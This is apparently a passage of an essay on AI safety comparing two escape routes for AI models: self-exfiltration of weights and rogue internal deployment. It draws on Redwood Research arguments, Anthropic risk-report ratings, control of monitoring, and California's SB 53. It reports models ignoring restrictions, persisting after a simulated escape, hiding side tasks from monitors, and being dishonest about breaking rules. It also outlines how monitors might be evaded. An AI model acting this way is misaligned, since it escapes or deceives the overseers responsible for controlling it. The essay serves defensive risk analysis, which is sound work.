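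Leike was less alarmed about the harm, which he thought could include a lot of chaos without necessarily being catastrophic. He expected an escaped model to become outdated, since competing with the leading developers would take a great many GPUs and world-class research skills. It might instead find a way to pay its own cloud bills, perhaps through crime. Other criminals might steal it again, or it might try to sabotage efforts to regulate rogue AI.

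He also noticed that tighter security makes self-exfiltration less likely, but any model that still succeeds will be more capable and so do more harm. A company that halves the chance of an escape therefore reduces the expected harm by less than half.

A rogue internal deployment doesn't fit Leike's rule of thumb, because the model is running on the developer's servers but the developer doesn't control it. It also lacks the main weakness he saw in an escaped model. It already runs on infrastructure that has a large supply of GPUs, and possibly the code and data for the model that would otherwise make it obsolete.

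Buck Shlegeris called the internal route "underrated" in a June 2024 essay for Redwood Research. The following year, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered Claude Opus 4, assessed this route separately from self-exfiltration.

### Shlegeris's argument

Shlegeris's starting point is that a catastrophe probably takes many suspicious actions, while starting an unsupervised copy may take only a few. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each suspicious action. An agent that needs 1,000 such actions would go unnoticed about once in 23,000 attempts, but an agent that needs only five would go unnoticed 95% of the time. (This assumes the monitor's mistakes are independent, which Joe Collman doubted.)

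This is a good reason to fear unsupervised copies, but not to fear one route more than the other. An agent that steals its weights also escapes the monitor, and Anthropic expected that starting an exfiltration would take fairly few actions too.

Shlegeris ranks the internal route higher because he is confident in limits on outbound data. In the Redwood Research essay, he wrote that the internal route might be the bigger problem "mostly because I'm pretty bullish on simple interventions to prevent weight exfiltration." These limits make exfiltration less likely but barely reduce the risk of a rogue internal deployment.

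Upload limits are simple because all the traffic has to cross a few cables, and the rule can be a single number. In a Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt suggested physically splitting the signal from the fiber-optic cables so that several systems could measure the same traffic. Some of them could use hardware from a different manufacturing process, so a hidden flaw in one kind of chip would not compromise them all. A company has no equivalent place to watch for a rogue internal deployment, which uses the same processors, weights and internal network as legitimate research.

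Shlegeris's ranking therefore describes the risk that remains after a company has imposed a strict outbound limit. A company without one should probably build it first, because it is easier to build than a defense against every form of the internal route. His argument helps researchers decide where to look for new safeguards more than it helps a company decide which existing safeguard to install first.

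He also argues that a small foothold, such as 10 GPUs for an hour, can lead to a larger one. This raises the chance that a rogue internal deployment lasts, because the company could shut down many short deployments and still miss the one that grows.

How much it raises that chance depends on detection. Suppose each short foothold has a 2% chance of producing a lasting deployment and a 10% chance of being caught, and that the company stops all further attempts once it catches one. The agent would succeed before the company caught it about one time in six. If the company caught half of the footholds, the agent would succeed only about one time in 26. Catching short footholds is therefore valuable even when each one does little damage.

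Looking back on the essay later, Shlegeris still thought the point was very important and that people had underrated it when he wrote it. He had also become somewhat firmer in a view the essay had listed among his "hot takes," and now thought rogue internal deployment was probably more important to think about than self-exfiltration. His comparison was about companies that use possibly misaligned agents internally, so it doesn't cover theft by hackers or spies.

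### How Anthropic rates the two routes

Anthropic's risk reports allow a partial check on this argument, because the company has assessed both routes several times in the same format. For each route, it lists reasons to think serious harm is unlikely and rates how much each adds to its overall confidence. A "weak" rating means that Anthropic relies on that reason very little, not necessarily that the safeguard is badly designed.

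The table combines ratings from Anthropic (2025) with those from the February and April 2026 reports, with the reasons reworded for comparison.

| Route | Reason for reassurance | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration | The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration | Monitoring would probably catch an attempt | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
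| Self-exfiltration | Security around the weights | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Self-exfiltration | The model could do only limited harm outside | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration | The model would struggle to support itself | Moderate | Weak | Not listed |
| Rogue internal deployment | The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Rogue internal deployment | The model is unlikely to use the copy for harm | Not listed | Not listed | Moderate |
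| Rogue internal deployment | Monitoring and related safeguards | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Rogue internal deployment | Staff would notice the computing use | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Rogue internal deployment | The model would struggle with complex internal systems | Moderate | Not listed | Not listed |

Anthropic's 2025 ratings support Shlegeris. Anthropic considered monitoring a strong reason not to worry about self-exfiltration but only a weak reason not to worry about rogue internal deployment. By April 2026, it had lost confidence in its ability to catch an exfiltration and rated monitoring as weak for both.

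The ratings for weight security are less favorable to Shlegeris's ranking. In 2025, Anthropic said that its outbound limits and its requirement for a second person's approval gave "fairly strong assurances," but only against agents that were less capable than human experts or knew little about its systems. It thought these measures would probably stop an agent with a typical technical employee's permissions, but it didn't rule out a successful theft. In both 2026 reports, it rated weight security as weak. A low enough outbound limit would still delay even a very clever agent, unless the agent could change or get around it. But Shlegeris's ranking depends on exfiltration being close to solved, and Anthropic evidently doesn't consider it solved.

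The April ratings also separate the chance that a model starts a rogue deployment from the harm it might do with one. Anthropic had little confidence that Mythos Preview wouldn't start one, because the model sometimes ignored restrictions that got in the way of its task. It was more confident that the model wouldn't use a rogue deployment to cause harm. So the most likely rogue deployment may be one that an agent starts for a mundane reason.

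However, that copy would not necessarily stop by itself. In tests simulating the aftermath of an escape, Anthropic found that Opus 4 was very likely to keep pursuing whatever goals its new instructions set, and that it seemed unlikely to delete itself or report that it had escaped. Before an escape, by contrast, it tried to exfiltrate itself only in unusual conversations that had persuaded it over many turns that doing so was ethical. Anthropic could not rule out the same persistence in a rogue internal deployment. Tests showing that a model rarely starts an escape may therefore be weak evidence about whether the escape would last.

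None of these ratings is a probability. In 2025, Anthropic said it didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise estimate and couldn't confidently rank them by expected harm. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That estimate covers all the pathways together, so it doesn't show whether either route had become more likely than the other.

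### Is a copy inside less harmful than stolen weights?

Greenblatt partly disagrees with Shlegeris's emphasis. In the Redwood Research post, he judged that if attackers broke into a data center and used the model there without monitoring, this would be "probably considerably less bad than full exfiltration." If he is right, the internal route does less harm, and it may also be less likely to last.

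This argument is convincing when the attackers are people with their own resources. A foreign government that stole the weights could run as many copies as its hardware allowed, train away the model's refusals and keep the weights indefinitely. It would lose most of these advantages if it could use the model only inside the developer's data center.

An AI agent acting alone, by contrast, has no hardware ready to run on. Anthropic thought that a self-exfiltrated Claude would have less potential to cause catastrophic or irreversible harm than most of the other pathways in its reports. In February 2026, it suggested that the benefit of catching an attempt arguably outweighed the damage from a successful one, since a failed attempt would alert the company to a serious problem.

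Greenblatt was describing hackers, while Anthropic was describing a model trying to survive by itself, so their views don't really contradict each other. But if somebody stole the weights from the escaped model, the harm would be much closer to what Greenblatt feared. Anthropic's "limited harm" rating is therefore most persuasive for a model that nobody else would try to steal.

I expect an agent without outside help to have more opportunity for harm through the internal route than through exfiltration, mainly because the internal route gives it access to the next model.

 

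### Can't the company just shut it down?

Shlegeris himself points out that a developer can reliably shut down a rogue internal deployment, although at great expense. This makes the deployment less likely to last, but only if the developer discovers it. Shutting it down also doesn't undo any harm it has already caused.

In February 2026, Anthropic thought it could reverse most of the harm from a model sabotaging a few safety experiments if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly. It would need to catch only a small share of the attempts, because each discovery would prompt a search for the others. But it warned that with a rogue internal deployment, "even one successful launch could have serious consequences."

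In April, Anthropic added that monitors that review actions afterward are unsuitable for pathways involving unrecoverable actions. In its August report, Anthropic treated self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment together as the likely ways internal use could cause irreversible catastrophic harm, though it expected its safeguards to stop either in time.

Whether the objection holds depends on what the copy does first. If it spends weeks secretly doing research, the company has time to find it and may lose little, but a later shutdown may not help if the copy immediately disables a monitor or tries to send out the weights. A strict limit on outbound data is also useful here. It doesn't prevent the rogue deployment, but it blocks the copy from sending out the weights, which is the most permanent thing it could do.

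### Harm through approved work

Another objection is that a company could prevent every rogue deployment and still not be safe. A reader of Shlegeris's essay set out the argument needed to show otherwise: a catastrophe takes an enormous amount of skilled work, and AIs must do that work either under supervision or in a rogue deployment, so no catastrophe can happen if the company prevents rogue deployments and notices any large malicious project under supervision.

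The reader accepted this for plots that an outsider could attempt, such as ordering the proteins for a pandemic. Many people have the access to try such plots and disasters are rare, so the plots are presumably difficult. But an AI inside a developer could instead plant a flaw that later turns off part of a model's safety training, or propose a bad alignment plan and defend it against criticism. A future model would then do the difficult work. That model might run only in approved systems, because the company would wrongly believe it was safe.

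Greenblatt replied that the distinction would be more useful if the reasoning held, but was still quite useful without it. He noted that Shlegeris had never claimed that preventing rogue deployments was enough, and had discussed subtle manipulation as a separate danger.

The objection holds against anyone who treats the two routes as the whole problem, but it doesn't change how they compare with each other. In 2025, the pathway Anthropic considered most likely to cause a significant incident was the model leaking sensitive company information, rather than either of these routes. Such a leak takes little skill, but Anthropic expected it to contribute much less to a catastrophe.

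### Are present agents too clumsy?

The argument may also be premature. METR found that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not hide large ones from an active investigation. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says that David Rein, the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's defenses, found frontier models "comically bad" at key parts of the process. These weaknesses make an escape by either route less likely to last, but they probably affect the internal route more, because an agent that stays inside the company has to hide from the people best able to recognize it.

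Opus 4 was poor at concealing harmful work. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic gave models an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 could reason at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task in its reasoning. Anthropic cautioned that better prompting might have improved the results.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could hide its reasoning more reliably than earlier models, but still considered the model's covert abilities limited. In real use, Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model being dishonest about breaking restrictions, or trying to make its actions harder to notice, in fewer than 2 in a million completions (0.0002%). This figure excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

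An agent also needs less stealth if nobody is watching closely. Wiblin reports that Rein found some of Anthropic's cloud jobs running outside the company's monitoring. The blogger thezvi lists another lapse from Anthropic's August report, in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Agents in that position would not have to get past a monitor before starting an unauthorized copy.

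Events at OpenAI show how much detection depends on monitoring coverage. In April, Anthropic argued that if misaligned goals or plans spread to hundreds of copies of its model over a few days, an employee or researcher would probably come across them. Three months later, about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board for days before the company understood what they were doing. Anthropic's claim assumed safeguards like its own, and OpenAI had left its reasoning monitors off, so the incident doesn't disprove the claim. But OpenAI took days to understand the agents' activity even though they had made little effort to hide it.

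The objection therefore fairly describes what agents could do against an attentive company in early 2026. But it is a weak reason to delay building safeguards, because companies need time to install them and METR expected agents to improve substantially within months.

### What California's SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, covers both routes, but mainly by requiring developers to disclose what they do. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

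These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't limit outbound data or require companies to monitor every internal agent, so each company largely chooses its own safeguards.

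The incident-reporting rules treat the two routes differently. Weight exfiltration counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. But a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring can trigger a report before anyone is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

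A company might therefore have to report a rogue internal deployment that an agent launched by deception, but not a quiet theft of the weights by human hackers. The deception rule could also cover an agent that deceived its developer while stealing its own weights. It might not cover an agent that openly started an unmonitored copy to get around a rate limit, even though the copy could be just as dangerous.

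### When each route would matter more

The internal route is likely to be the greater risk at a company that strictly limits outbound data but gives research agents direct access to its best model's weights. It matters even more if those agents help build the next model, because a hidden copy could then do lasting harm without leaving the data center. Patchy monitoring and slow responses to alerts add to the danger by giving an agent time to extend a brief foothold.

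The external route is probably the greater risk at a company that sets loose limits on outgoing data, or whose agents can use its best model only through a closely monitored service. It also matters more if someone outside is ready to receive the weights. A government or criminal group could supply the hardware and money that an escaped model would otherwise lack, making the escape more harmful and more likely to last.

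A company's own safeguards can change which route is more dangerous. In the example at the start of this section, the two routes were equally dangerous. If the company tightened its outbound limit and made exfiltration ten times less likely to start, the internal route would become ten times as dangerous as the external one. If it instead moved its weights behind a monitored service, making a rogue internal deployment 20 times less likely to start and exfiltration five times less likely, both risks would fall, but the external route would be four times as dangerous as the internal one.

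A pause in AI development could also change which of the two routes ranks as more dangerous. In the comments on *…but have the weights left the server?*, one reader expected escaped AIs to be damaging but unable to improve faster than the AIs inside leading companies. The reader also thought escaped AIs might contribute to an AI takeover by making a pause impossible. Leike expects a stolen model to become outdated, which assumes that developers keep releasing better ones. If they stopped, the stolen model would keep its relative strength, while a rogue copy inside a company would have no new model to corrupt.
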